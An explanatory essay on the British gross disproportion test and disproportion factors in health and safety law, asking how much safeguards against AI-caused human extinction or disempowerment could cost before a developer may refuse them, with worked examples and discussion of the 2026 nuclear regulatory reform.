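# Gross disproportion and human extinction: how much AI safeguards must cost before they can be refused

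## What does the gross disproportion test ask, and what is a disproportion factor?

Under the gross disproportion test in British health and safety law, a business whose work creates a risk must take every practicable measure to reduce it, unless the cost of a measure is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The test began with coal mines and factories. Regulators now apply it to chemical plants, pipelines and nuclear power stations, where even the worst accident leaves most of the world unaffected.

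Some researchers fear that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. Safeguards against this can cost money, delay development or require a developer not to build some systems. How large would these burdens have to be before a developer could reasonably refuse them? The British test is a natural place to look for an answer, because judges and regulators have spent more than seventy years working out when cost is a valid reason not to take a safety measure.

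### The duty and the two scales

The modern duty comes from the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and section 3 creates a similar duty to other people the work may endanger. Whoever owes the duty is called the duty-holder. Engineers more often speak of reducing a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats the two phrases as interchangeable outside formal legal drafting.

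The Act does not define "reasonably practicable". Its meaning comes from the courts, above all from the Court of Appeal's 1949 decision in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. Joseph Edwards, a colliery timberman, was killed when part of the side of an underground roadway fell on him. The rock had a hidden flaw, and no timber or lining held it in place. Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, a mine owner had to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure unless the owner could prove that this was not reasonably practicable. The Board argued that if it had to support this roadway, it would have to support every roadway in every mine, which it could not afford. The court rejected this argument because only some roadways needed support, and the Board had never compared the risk in those with the cost of making them safe.

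Lord Justice Asquith said an owner should make that comparison by weighing the "quantum of risk", or amount of risk, against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner has a defence only if there is "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice, and must do the weighing before the accident. The greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry, according to another sentence from the case, which the United Kingdom Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association reproduces in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, UKOPA (2019). The idea of a disproportion factor that rises with the risk comes from that sentence.

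HSE presumes that the duty-holder will adopt the safeguard, and the duty-holder must show why it should not. In a prosecution, the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40* requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

Judges have disagreed about the word "gross". In 2011 Lord Mance, in the Supreme Court, called a requirement of substantial disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the words of a similar statute. A county court judge relied on that remark when he dismissed the claim of Lee Walsh, a driver's mate who had fallen about a metre from the back of a delivery van while its tail lift was down. The judge simply balanced the risk against the trouble of keeping the lift raised. Mr Justice Martin Spencer held on appeal that this was the wrong test (*Walsh v CP Hart & Sons Ltd*, High Court, 2020). He said the employer had to show that the cost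 and difficulty substantially outweighed the risk, because a "mere balancing act" would weaken the duty. In support he cited *Edwards* and a 1954 speech by Lord Reid, who thought that courts should be slow to excuse an employer where lives were at stake. Regulators also take this view, though Lord Mance's doubt remains.

### The test as a formula

Asquith spoke of a "computation", and regulators and industry have since given it a numerical form. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, has the core of it: a measure is not worth doing if its costs divided by its benefits exceed a "disproportion factor". The benefit of a safeguard is the fall in the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss that the accident would cause. A duty-holder may therefore refuse a safeguard only if

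C > DF × Δp × L

where the terms have these meanings:

- C is the sacrifice in pounds. It takes in installation, operation, training and maintenance, and business lost while the plant is shut, as slides from UKOPA (2006) list them. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025), allows only the extra downtime that the safeguard causes, not an outage that would have happened anyway. It also ignores whether the duty-holder can afford the measure.
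- Δp is the fall in probability: the chance of the accident without the safeguard, minus the chance with it, over the same period.
- L is the monetised loss if the accident happens. Deaths usually dominate it, but ONR also counts clean-up and wider economic harm where an accident reaches beyond the site.
- DF is the disproportion factor, the ratio of cost to monetised benefit up to which the duty-holder must still adopt the safeguard.

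With a factor of one, the test is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which calls for a safeguard if its benefits cover its costs. Any higher factor obliges the duty-holder to spend more on safety than the safety is worth in money terms. The starting level of risk affects the right-hand side only through DF. Two safeguards that each cut a probability by one in a thousand have the same Δp, even if one of them is at a far more dangerous plant. HSE allows for the difference by accepting a larger DF where the initial risk is larger.

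To include deaths in L, an appraisal needs a value of preventing a fatality (VPF), which is the sum it assigns to preventing one statistical death. American agencies call this the value of a statistical life. Suppose that 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from some hazard, and each would pay £20 to remove it. Together they would pay £2 million, and removing the hazard would prevent one death on average, though nobody could say whose. The VPF is therefore £2 million, but this is not the price of any particular person's life. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends wider use of such values for consistency, so that officials do not spend heavily on reducing one danger and neglect another.

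HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, gives a current figure of £2,264,000 for each fatal injury, in 2025 prices. HSE calls this an appraisal value rather than a VPF, but it serves the same purpose. Of this, £1,694,000 is the human cost, a monetary estimate of the lost life, and £570,000 is financial cost such as lost output, healthcare, insurance and legal work. HSE warns that the estimates are very uncertain and advises analysts to test whether a different value would change the answer.

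In its introductory guide, HSE says that £1 million is obviously too much to spend to spare five workers bruised knees, and obviously proportionate to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people. The formula shows that the second judgement depends on how much the safeguard reduces the chance of an explosion, which the example leaves out. At HSE's value, 150 deaths come to about £340 million. At a factor of one, a £1 million safeguard is justified only if it cuts the chance of the explosion by at least 1 in 340. At a factor of ten, a cut of 1 in 3,400 is enough to make it compulsory.

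### An ordinary case

In an invented example, five people work close to a storage tank at a fuel depot, and an explosion would kill all five. Engineers estimate the chance of an explosion at 1 in 2,000 a year, and an automatic shut-off system would reduce it to 1 in 10,000. The system would cost £500,000 to buy and maintain over the depot's remaining 25 years.

The system lowers the probability by 4 in 10,000 a year, or about 1 in 100 over the remaining life of the depot. Five deaths at £2,264,000 each make a loss of £11,320,000. Leaving aside damage to property, the system's benefit is a hundredth of that, or £113,200. The cost is about 4.4 times the benefit.

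| Disproportion factor | Most the operator must spend | Verdict on the £500,000 system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £113,200 | The operator may refuse it |
| 3 | £339,600 | The operator may refuse it |
| 10 | £1,132,000 | The operator must install it |

The depot is the same in every row, so the verdict depends entirely on the factor, which is the only term nobody can measure. In its principles for cost-benefit analysis, HSE says that it has no algorithm for deciding when a disproportion is gross, and that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what should go into the decision. Regulators use rules of thumb, with factors of up to about ten for high risks to the public.

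The other inputs also matter, though less in this case. HSE has analysts discount future costs at 3.5% a year, but because it expects people to value safety more as they grow richer, the effective rate for safety benefits is only about 1.5%. Discounting 25 years of benefits at that rate reduces their value from £113,200 to roughly £94,000 and raises the ratio of cost to benefit to 5.3, so the system is still compulsory at a factor of ten. But if the engineers had overestimated the fall in probability by a factor of three, the undiscounted ratio would be about 13, and the operator could refuse. HSE therefore wants duty-holders who rely on such a calculation to vary the assumptions and check whether the answer changes.

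### Judgement first, arithmetic second

ONR describes the legal test as "primarily a qualitative one", and the formula does not replace it. ONR reduces the test to two questions: what more could the duty-holder do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't the duty-holder do it? Most cases need no calculation because the industry already has established precautions, which regulators call relevant good practice, and following them normally satisfies the law. An operator that wants to do something different must show that the alternative protects people at least as well. HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument for leaving out a safeguard, or as a way of undermining established standards.

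The courts take a similar approach. Stephen Gilles, an American law professor, studied several decades of English decisions for *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law* (2002) and found that judges weighed precautions intuitively and in words, with hardly any attempt at precision. He suspected that the difference between a simple balance and a disproportion test might matter little in ordinary negligence cases. That seems plausible for a van and a tail lift, where the risk is plain and the precaution is nearly free. But when a safeguard costs billions and its effect is uncertain, the choice between a factor of one and a factor of ten could decide whether it is required.

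Calculation is useful where good practice does not cover a risk. HSE reserves detailed cost-benefit analysis mainly for high-hazard industries and for new technologies with potentially serious consequences, where it asks duty-holders to compare the risk with the sacrifice directly, from first principles. Advanced AI fits that description, but it lacks the kind of failure record that engineers at a fuel depot would use to estimate Δp. The calculation is therefore weakest in the kind of case that seems to need it most.

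Regulators also use the tolerability of risk framework, which sorts risks into three bands. The top band contains intolerable risks, which ONR now calls unacceptable and which regulators rule out in principle whatever the benefits of the activity. The bottom band contains broadly acceptable risks, comparable to those of crossing the road. The middle band is the tolerable region. People accept these risks in return for some benefit, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, but only on the expectation that duty-holders keep them ALARP. The bands have numerical limits for both the risk to one individual and societal risk, which is the risk of an event that kills many people at once. The legal duty is separate from the bands and applies in all of them. ONR says a duty-holder can do everything reasonably practicable and still be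 left with an unacceptable risk.

### When the loss is everyone

Human extinction means the death of every human being. Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive, perhaps even in comfort, but permanently lose control of their future to AI systems or whoever commands them. A safeguard on advanced AI might make either outcome less likely, so both are candidates for L.

Neither extinction nor disempowerment fits the VPF easily. A VPF is based on what people would give up for a small improvement in their own safety, while everyone around them carries on living. Multiplying it by the number of people alive gives a very large but finite sum, which leaves out everyone who might have lived later. It also values preventing the last few thousand deaths, which turn a catastrophe into an extinction, no more than preventing the first few thousand, which is not obviously right. If disempowerment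 kills nobody, the VPF is multiplied by zero, and the formula puts no value on preventing it beyond whatever economic damage someone can identify.

Suppose instead that the loss is too great for any finite sum to represent. Then the right-hand side of the formula exceeds every possible cost as long as Δp is above zero. The disproportion factor stops mattering, because ten times an unlimited loss is no larger than the loss itself. A developer could never refuse a safeguard on grounds of cost, even one that would consume most of the world's income to cut the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. Few people would accept that rule at a fuel depot, where five lives are at stake and the operator can eventually say that it has spent enough. It is less clear how much spending would be enough when everyone's life, or everyone's future, is at stake.

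## How do UK regulators raise the factor with risk, and is ten a ceiling?

The factors that British regulators use go back about forty years, to the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, suggested there how many times its benefit a safeguard might cost before the disproportion became gross. He proposed a factor of up to three for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he proposed about two where the risk was low and about ten where it was high.

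ONR repeats all three figures in its October 2025 guide. HSE calls them rules of thumb. Its nuclear inspectors used them as a starting point, and its inspectors of chemical plants and other hazardous installations used similar figures. Neither regulator explains how Locke arrived at the numbers, or why workers should get a lower factor than the public. Perhaps the thinking was that workers, unlike people living nearby, know about the danger and are paid to face it.

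Whether the people at risk are employees or members of the public can decide a case. The shut-off system at the fuel depot cost about 4.4 times its benefit. If the five people beside the tank are the operator's employees, the operator can refuse the system under Locke's factor of three. If they are members of the public facing the same high risk, the operator must install it under a factor of ten, although the explosion would kill as many people and the system would cost the same.

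### The rising scale for major hazards

HSE developed these figures into a rough scale in a circular for its inspectors of major-hazard sites, SPC/Permissioning/39. Its title is *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HID being HSE's Hazardous Installations Directorate. An inspector first divides the cost of a measure by the number of deaths it should prevent, then divides the result by the VPF. When deaths are the only loss, this gives the same ratio as dividing C by Δp × L. The circular then sets the factor as follows:

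- Close to the broadly acceptable region, the factor is at least one, and possibly at least two.
- At the boundary with the unacceptable region, it is at least ten.
- Between the two, it is a matter of professional judgement.

The words "at least" make ten a minimum. An operator at the upper boundary cannot justify refusing a measure by showing that it costs nine times its benefit, and even twelve times may not be enough, because the inspector may think the factor should be fifteen. At the lower end, HSE hesitated between one and two because it doubted that a calculated ratio of two differs significantly from a ratio of one.

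The circular has no separate factor for workers. Inspectors consider risks to employees and to other people separately, but in the same way. Each worker at the depot has a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an explosion each year, half the level HSE treats as unacceptable for workers. At that level of risk, a cost-to-benefit ratio of 4.4 is not grossly disproportionate, so the operator would probably have to install a system that Locke's figure for workers would have let it refuse.

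HSE admits in its companion circular on sites with major accident hazards that it "is still unclear" how steeply the factor should rise between the two ends. The answer can change whether a safeguard is required. For the public, the region between the boundaries runs from an annual risk of death of 1 in a million up to 1 in 10,000. If the factor rises from one to ten in a straight line as the risk grows, it is only 1.8 for someone whose risk is 1 in 100,000. If it rises by the same amount every time the risk grows tenfold, it is 5.5 for the same person. A safeguard that costs four times its benefit would therefore be compulsory only under the second method.

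The companion circular also mentions ten as an upper value, though in effect only as one that somebody "has suggested". This is consistent with the minimum of ten in SPC/Permissioning/39 only if the factor at the boundary is exactly ten. Above the boundary, operators must take measures almost regardless of cost, which the companion circular says implies a "very high, or infinite" factor. This is the closest HSE's guidance comes to an unbounded factor, and the circular acknowledges in the same sentence that cost-benefit analysis and gross disproportion do not apply there. The phrase also concerns people whose individual risk of death is too high, so it does not make the factor infinite for an accident merely because the accident would be very large.

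HSE has since marked both circulars as withdrawn, without giving a reason on either page. They are still good evidence of how inspectors made these judgements, but operators and campaigners can no longer cite them as current instructions. HSE's separate principles for cost-benefit analysis are not marked as withdrawn, and they still allow a higher ratio of cost to benefit where the risk is higher.

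### Other published factors

Other guidance uses ten in several ways. The HSE checklist of 2004, in the draft that UKOPA keeps, works through an example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant has 25 years left to run. At the values of the time, eliminating the risk was worth £8,200. The checklist says that the factor should reflect the severe consequences but that more than ten "is unlikely", so the company might have to spend up to about £82,000. The company would have to justify using a smaller factor.

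The sum is small for an accident with 260 casualties because the chance of the accident over the plant's remaining life is only 1 in 4,000. Raising the factor from one to ten adds about £74,000 to what the company must spend. If the engineers had put the chance of an explosion at 1 in 1,000 a year, the sum would have been a hundred times larger, whatever the factor.

According to the checklist, some inputs may also be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Unless the company has already used the most cautious values, exceeding the limit by less than that factor is not a compelling reason to refuse. With a limit of ten and a factor of three, a company could refuse with confidence only when the cost reached about thirty times the benefit.

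Thirty also appears in *The application of ALARP and Cost benefit Analysis* (Rushton, 2006), a talk that an HSE specialist inspector gave to pipeline operators in May 2006. Rushton listed the steps of a calculation, one of which was to select a gross disproportion factor, "rarely >~30". He did not say where the figure came from or whether it was related to the margin for uncertainty. Another slide jokingly labels rising factors from "Good business" to "Going out of business". His worked example used ten, but since he called factors above thirty rare, he presumably accepted that some lie between ten and thirty.

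Rushton also showed the criteria that the oil company BP had set for itself and published in 1994. BP considered a measure worthwhile if it cost less than $1 million for each death it prevented, and not worthwhile above $10 million except in extraordinary circumstances. It left the tenfold range between those limits to judgement. Below the criteria, he listed the cost of sub-sea isolation valves as £80 million per life saved, about sixty times the £1.3 million at which he valued preventing a death.

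UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) recommends a factor of ten to any pipeline operator among its members that has not set its own. In one of its invented examples, protective slabs over 300 metres of rural pipeline would cost £375,000, or £9,375 a year over 40 years, and would prevent 0.00037 casualties a year. This comes to £25.35 million for each casualty prevented, or 10.1 times the guide's VPF of £2.5 million. The guide calls that borderline and tells the operator to check that its assumptions are cautious before deciding against the slabs. Relaying the section with thicker pipe would cost 24.9 times its benefit, which the guide treats as grossly disproportionate. If the limit were Rushton's thirty, the operator would have to lay the thicker pipe.

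The same guide says that the limit should rise with the risk, which is hard to reconcile with recommending one number for everyone. Under a flat factor of ten, operators have to do more than under HSE's scale where the risk is low, but they may have to do less near the unacceptable region, where HSE's scale starts at ten and has no stated maximum.

In Ireland, a duty-holder needs a "robust justification" to use a disproportion factor below ten, according to UKOPA's summary of the energy regulator's current guidance. The summary mentions no upper limit on the factor. The original guidance, CER's *ALARP Demonstration Guidance Document*, defined a cost as grossly disproportionate when the cost of preventing a death exceeded a set sum multiplied by the factor. UKOPA gives the current sum as at least €3.1 million and says a duty-holder can never refuse a measure that costs less than twice that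 sum for each death prevented.

| Guidance | Factor | What the figure of ten means |
|---|---|---|
| Locke at Sizewell B, repeated by ONR | Up to 3 for workers; about 2 to 10 for the public | The figure for high public risks |
| HSE, SPC/Permissioning/39 (withdrawn) | At least 1 or 2, rising to at least 10 | A minimum at the unacceptable boundary |
| HSE, companion circular (withdrawn) | 1 upwards | A suggested upper value |
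| HSE checklist, 2004 draft kept by UKOPA | 1 upwards | More is "unlikely" for an explosion that kills 20 |
| Rushton, 2006 | Rarely above about 30 | The value in his worked example |
| UKOPA, 2026 guide | 10 | The recommended limit |
| Irish guidance, as summarised by UKOPA | At least 2 | Anything lower needs robust justification |

### Severity is only part of the risk

ONR defines risk as a combination of likelihood and severity, and the checklist likewise bases the factor on both how bad an accident would be and how often it might happen. The guidance therefore does not support giving human extinction the highest factor solely because it is the most severe outcome possible.

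According to the companion circular, HSE gave its inspectors tools for estimating the average number of deaths a site would cause each year, and they could use the result to decide what level of disproportion to assume. By that measure the chemical plant, with 20 deaths at odds of 1 in 100,000, causes 0.0002 deaths a year. A workshop with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fire that kills two people causes 0.002. The workshop would get the higher factor even though its worst accident is a tenth as deadly.

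Under SPC/Permissioning/39, inspectors gave more weight to hazards that could cause severe harm, such as a major explosion in a built-up area. They could also take into account nearby schools and hospitals, whose occupants are harder to evacuate. Where the worst case was very serious or the uncertainty large, they expected operators to adopt any measure that seemed reasonable at first sight. The guidance gave no figures for any of these adjustments.

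Extinction is hard to fit into this scheme because individual risk and societal risk can point to very different factors. Suppose a technology has a one in a billion chance each year of killing everyone. Each person's own risk is then a thousandth of the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable, which points to a very low factor or to no further action at all. But with about eight billion people alive, the technology causes eight deaths a year on average, 40,000 times as many as the chemical plant, which points to a very high factor. HSE told inspectors that an operator had to implement a measure if either individual or societal risk showed it to be reasonably practicable. Under that rule, societal risk would take precedence. However, HSE wrote the rule for industrial sites with a few thousand neighbours and probably did not have the world's population in mind.

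Justifying a factor of ten or more for a safeguard on advanced AI therefore requires an argument about how likely the catastrophe is, as well as how bad. That argument may be easy to make if the probability is close to what many AI researchers fear. If the probability is very small, the case for such a factor depends entirely on counting deaths across the whole population.

The uncertainty is also much greater than in the examples. HSE thought that estimates of how often an industrial accident might happen could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If two competent assessors of an AI system differ by a factor of a hundred on the chance of disaster, one may find a safeguard clearly compulsory and the other find it excessive. Choosing between disproportion factors of ten and thirty will not resolve that disagreement.

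### No legal maximum

No court or statute sets an upper limit on the factor. Neither HSE nor ONR finds definitive legal guidance on what counts as gross. The UK government's response to a review of nuclear regulation, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), accepts that the law does not define the term. A regulator that asked an AI developer to spend fifty times a safeguard's calculated benefit would therefore break no known numerical rule.

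It would have no authority for the figure either. A court that had never heard of a factor above ten might well decide that a ratio of fifteen was gross, and the developer could cite the older guidance in support. The word "gross" also suggests that some level of disproportion must be enough to justify refusing a safeguard. UKOPA's guide explains that a company could spend "boundless time, effort and money" trying to reduce a risk to zero, so the law has to limit what it requires or economic activity would cease. The absence of a stated maximum leaves room for a factor well above ten, but it is weak evidence that the factor can be infinite.

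A legal cap on the factor would not cap the required spending if the loss, L, were unlimited. Working out how much a developer must spend to prevent extinction therefore requires settling the value of L, whether or not the factor is capped.

### Challenges to the test

All these factors assume that the disproportion must be gross. Lord Mance doubted that in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2011. Workers in knitting factories had sued over hearing damage from noise that mostly stayed within the official guidance of the time. Section 29 of the Factories Act 1961 required their employers to keep workplaces safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". The court found for the employers by three votes to two, largely because the majority judged safety by the standards of the period.

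If courts applied Lord Mance's remark to the 1974 Act, the factor would fall to about one, and the figures from Sizewell B onwards would have no legal basis. The High Court declined to do so in *Walsh*. But *Edwards* is a Court of Appeal decision and Lord Mance's remark comes from a higher court, so a company facing a very expensive safeguard would have good reason to raise the point again.

The next challenge came from the nuclear industry and the government, over the cost of building power stations. In 2025 ministers asked the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by John Fingleton, an economist and former head of the Office of Fair Trading, to review nuclear regulation. In its interim report, the taskforce found that many of those it consulted wanted a fresh look at how the industry applies ALARP, particularly the words "reasonably practicable". The final report, the *Nuclear Regulatory Review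 2025*, followed in November with 47 recommendations. In his covering letter, Fingleton put risk aversion first among three regulatory causes of high cost and delay.

In its March 2026 reply, the government agreed that a culture of risk aversion had stretched ALARP "beyond what is proportionate", and promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation so that nuclear employers would know what it meant in practice. Ministers were to consult by the summer on a definition that kept the existing level of protection for workers and the public, and to finalise any changes by the end of the year. Minhinick (2026) notes in a law firm's summary, *Building our nuclear nation*, that the government accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations but will not carry out all of them exactly as proposed.

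The definition will need careful drafting. Under the government's own account of the case law, a duty-holder must take a measure "provided that the benefit in risk reduction is not 'grossly disproportionate' to the cost". This reverses the test and, read literally, would excuse a duty-holder from a safeguard with enormous benefits and a trivial cost. The slip is presumably accidental, but it would matter a good deal in a statute.

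Parliament could define gross disproportion as a fixed multiple, which would give the nuclear industry its first legal ceiling. It could enact a scale that rises with the risk, but would then have to decide how steeply, which HSE left open. Or it could replace "grossly" with another word, such as "substantially", and leave the numbers to regulators as before. The promise to maintain protection makes a factor near one unlikely, but gives little indication of whether the top of the scale should be ten, thirty or unspecified.

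The government also promised an expert panel to define "broadly acceptable", "tolerable" and "intolerable" for nuclear sites. The panel could lower the factor in some cases without changing the gross disproportion test. If it reclassified a risk from tolerable to broadly acceptable, an operator that might have had to spend twice the value of a safeguard would usually need only to follow good practice. The legal duty would still apply, but inspectors would rarely press for more.

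The government's main example of excessive caution is ONR's target for the public's radiation dose from a nuclear site, 0.02 millisieverts a year. The average person in the UK receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources, 130 times as much. The comparison supports spending less on tiny routine doses, but it is irrelevant to how much an operator should spend to prevent a reactor accident that could contaminate a large area. The risk of an AI catastrophe resembles the risk of such an accident.

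Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the taskforce criticised current interpretations of ALARP without making its evidence easy to check, and that it barely discussed the low-probability, high-consequence accidents that set nuclear power apart. Both are critics of nuclear power in general, and much of their brief concerns whether Britain should build reactors at all. Their point about accidents still stands when applied to the factor, because the case for a high factor depends on those accidents.

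### Progress since March 2026

The reform has moved unevenly. The body that oversees its delivery first met in July, according to ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026). It checks whether departments and regulators are carrying out the recommendations. A separate panel is to define tolerable risk, and its report was due in June. Some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late by the end of September, according to an assessment by the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, that Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*. The centre found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations.

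ONR has moved faster on its own guidance. It has published a policy on relevant good practice, which emphasises that the concept comes from regulators and does not appear in legislation. It is also revising its Safety Assessment Principles, which its inspectors use to judge whether a nuclear site is safe enough. The consultation ran from 27 July to 18 September, and ONR expected to publish the final version in December 2026, according to a notice reproduced by nuclear-news (2026) in *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*. The principles contain the numerical targets that define unacceptable and broadly acceptable risks at nuclear sites, so changing those targets would also change where inspectors expect a high factor, but the principles cannot change the legal meaning of gross disproportion.

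That remains for ministers and Parliament, whose progress is harder to follow in public. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) describes the replies that ONR and the Environment Agency sent to the Chancellor in September. It covers new guidance on safety cases, a more flexible way of assessing reactor designs and a commission to settle disputes between regulators, but does not mention the promised definition. The government's deadline for the reforms as a whole is the end of 2027, a year after the original target for the definition, though that depends on how much time Parliament needs.

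HSE's own review matters more for industries outside the nuclear sector. In a notice last updated in June 2025, HSE said it was reviewing the ALARP guidelines it had issued to inspectors in 2001 but did not intend to change the principles of the tolerability of risk framework. A nuclear definition would leave other employers under the test from *Edwards*, and their inspectors would still have to decide without a statutory number when a cost was grossly disproportionate.

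## Should each life count for more when more lives are at stake?

If a disaster would kill a thousand times as many people, the loss in the formula, L, is already a thousand times as large. Also raising the disproportion factor, DF, because more people would die would count severity twice.

Suppose the fuel depot's storage tank stood beside a town, so that an explosion would kill 5,000 people instead of five. The shut-off system still cuts the chance of an explosion by about 1 in 100 over the life of the depot. With a factor of three in both cases, the most the operator must spend rises in proportion to the number of deaths, from about £340,000 to £340 million. If the regulator raises the factor to ten for the larger accident, the limit becomes £1.13 billion. The operator must then spend up to £22.6 million for each death it can expect to prevent, compared with £6.8 million at the original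 depot. The same £22.6 million would prevent about three deaths at sites like the original one.

A factor that rises with each person's own risk does not have this problem, because the starting risk appears nowhere else in the formula. It also has some economic support. HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005) explains that people should be willing to pay more for the same cut in risk when their starting risk is higher. But the effect is slight at low risks. In the simplest economic model, willingness to pay rises in proportion to 1/(1 − p), where p is the starting chance of death, so someone facing a risk of 1 in 10,000 would pay only about 0.01% more than someone facing almost none.

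In practice, severity does affect the factor. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) reports that the railway inspectorate's rule of thumb was a factor of one to two for low individual risks, but three if there was also some societal risk. Radov, Spackman and Koenig interviewed nuclear inspectors and companies for *The economic impact of ONR safety regulation* (2016) and found only one use of a numerical factor, which was ten, apparently because the hazard was large.

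### Why have a factor above one at all?

*ALARP* (Jones-Lee and Aven, 2011) tries to resolve the apparent conflict between gross disproportion and ordinary cost-benefit analysis. This conflict is awkward for any regulator that uses a VPF, because if the VPF correctly measures what people would give up for safety, a disproportion factor of ten makes them buy safety at ten times the price they would choose to pay.

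Jones-Lee and Spackman would drop the word "gross" and require a rail safety measure only if its benefits exceed its costs. They point out that the values British appraisals place on safety have risen about fortyfold in real terms since the 1950s. Radov and colleagues find that the official value of preventing a fatality (VPF) for 2009 was about 60 times the compensation Joseph Edwards's widow received in 1949, after adjusting for inflation. A cost that looked grossly disproportionate to Lord Justice Asquith might therefore be proportionate today. This is a good argument against keeping the word "gross" without considering the value of safety it was originally applied to, though nobody knows what value, if any, Asquith had in mind.

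A factor above one still makes sense if the calculation leaves something out or tends to come out too low.

Uncertainty can have that effect. Suppose engineers estimate the chance of an accident at 1 in 10,000 but think the true figure could equally well be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Those two figures average about 1 in 2,000, five times the central estimate. A company that used the central estimate would understate the benefit of removing the risk, and multiplying the benefit by about five would correct this. If the company had already used the average, multiplying by five would count the uncertainty twice.

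None of this depends on how many people would die. Engineers usually know less about very large accidents because fewer have happened, so uncertainty and severity often rise together. But a new chemical process that endangers two technicians may be far less well understood than an old dam above a town, and on this argument the new process should have the higher factor.

Another possibility is that the estimates leave out some harms. A VPF excludes people's concern for strangers who might die in the same accident, although HM Treasury thinks people may have allowed for the grief that their own deaths would cause family and friends. Estimates of the damage from nuclear accidents have also had gaps. Radov and colleagues mention effects on the nuclear industry and future energy policy, which the regulator's model did not cover.

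If N people would die, V is the value of preventing each death and H is the harm left out, the factor needed to correct the calculation is

DF = 1 + H / (N × V)

This rises with the size of the accident only if H grows faster than the number of deaths. Some omitted harms do not, such as the cost of a public inquiry, which is much the same after 20 deaths as after 200 and so adds less per death to the larger accident. Social disruption is more likely to. A city that lost 1% of its people could probably keep its hospitals and water supply running, but a city that lost half of them might not, and many of the survivors would then die.

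Even so, adding an estimate of the disruption to L would be clearer. Radov and colleagues warn that a multiplier "risks appearing arbitrary", and prefer open professional judgement about each missing item. A multiplier also doesn't show which harms it covers, so a regulator may use it for harms that somebody else has already counted.

### Does the public want large accidents weighted more heavily?

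The remaining reason is that people might find it worse for many to die together than for the same number to die separately. British Rail once worked on that assumption. From 1994 it valued preventing a death at £2 million, 2.8 times the figure used for road safety, when a risk affected many people who had little or no control over it, or when the starting risk was high. It based the difference on expert opinion.

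London Underground asked its passengers whether each life should count for more when more lives are at stake. A fire at King's Cross station had killed 31 people in 1987, and about half of all Underground deaths were likely to come from accidents that killed ten or more. Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) reported the main study in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*. Thirty groups of six to eight people, all of whom used both the Underground and cars, discussed the issues and then answered questions individually.

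Of the 222 people who answered, 67% disagreed and 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. The researchers then offered two safety schemes that cost the same and would prevent the same number of deaths over 25 years. Forty-six per cent preferred the scheme that prevented small accidents, 23% preferred the one that prevented large accidents, and 31% thought them equally good. People with a preference also said how many deaths the other scheme would have to prevent to be as good. On average, respondents gave a death in a large accident 0.98 times the weight of a death in a small one.

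Passengers valued safety on the Underground more highly than on the roads. Jones-Lee and Loomes attributed the difference to control, voluntariness and responsibility, and concluded that it owed "nothing whatsoever" to the possibility of a catastrophe.

Some participants doubted that spending could prevent large accidents, whose causes seemed unique and unpredictable. They may have been discounting the safeguard's effect rather than the importance of the deaths, even though they were told in the question that both schemes would save the same number of lives.

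Later rail studies found little more support for valuing each life more highly in large accidents. In 1998, 20% of participants thought the possibility of large accidents was a good reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety. After a collision at Ladbroke Grove in west London killed 31 people the following year, the figure in a new sample was 23%. In two surveys in 2006, almost 3,000 respondents in total valued preventing a death in a large collision 1.18 times as highly as preventing one in a single-death accident. For a death in a tunnel fire, the ratio was 1.11. *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* (Covey, Robinson and colleagues, 2010) did not find the premium for large accidents significant.

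These ratios depend on how the researchers average the answers. If half the respondents value deaths in large accidents twice as highly as deaths in small ones, and the other half value them half as highly, the average ratio is 1.25 to one in favour of large accidents. If each ratio is inverted before averaging, the result is 1.25 to one in favour of small accidents. To avoid this, the later studies gave each person's preferred option a score of one and the other option a fraction, then compared the average scores. Philip Thomas, an engineering professor at City University London, objects that this method is biased towards low values. *Biased statistic leads to less spending for severe railway accidents* reports his view that the method led the rail industry in 2003 to stop spending three times as much to prevent deaths in catastrophic accidents.

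He has a point about strong preferences. If one person gives large accidents ten times the weight and another gives them equal weight, the ordinary average is 5.5 but the newer method gives 1.8. The Underground result, however, does not depend on the choice of method. The ordinary average was 0.98, and the newer method lowers it to 0.79. Twice as many people preferred the scheme for small accidents, and that count does not involve averaging.

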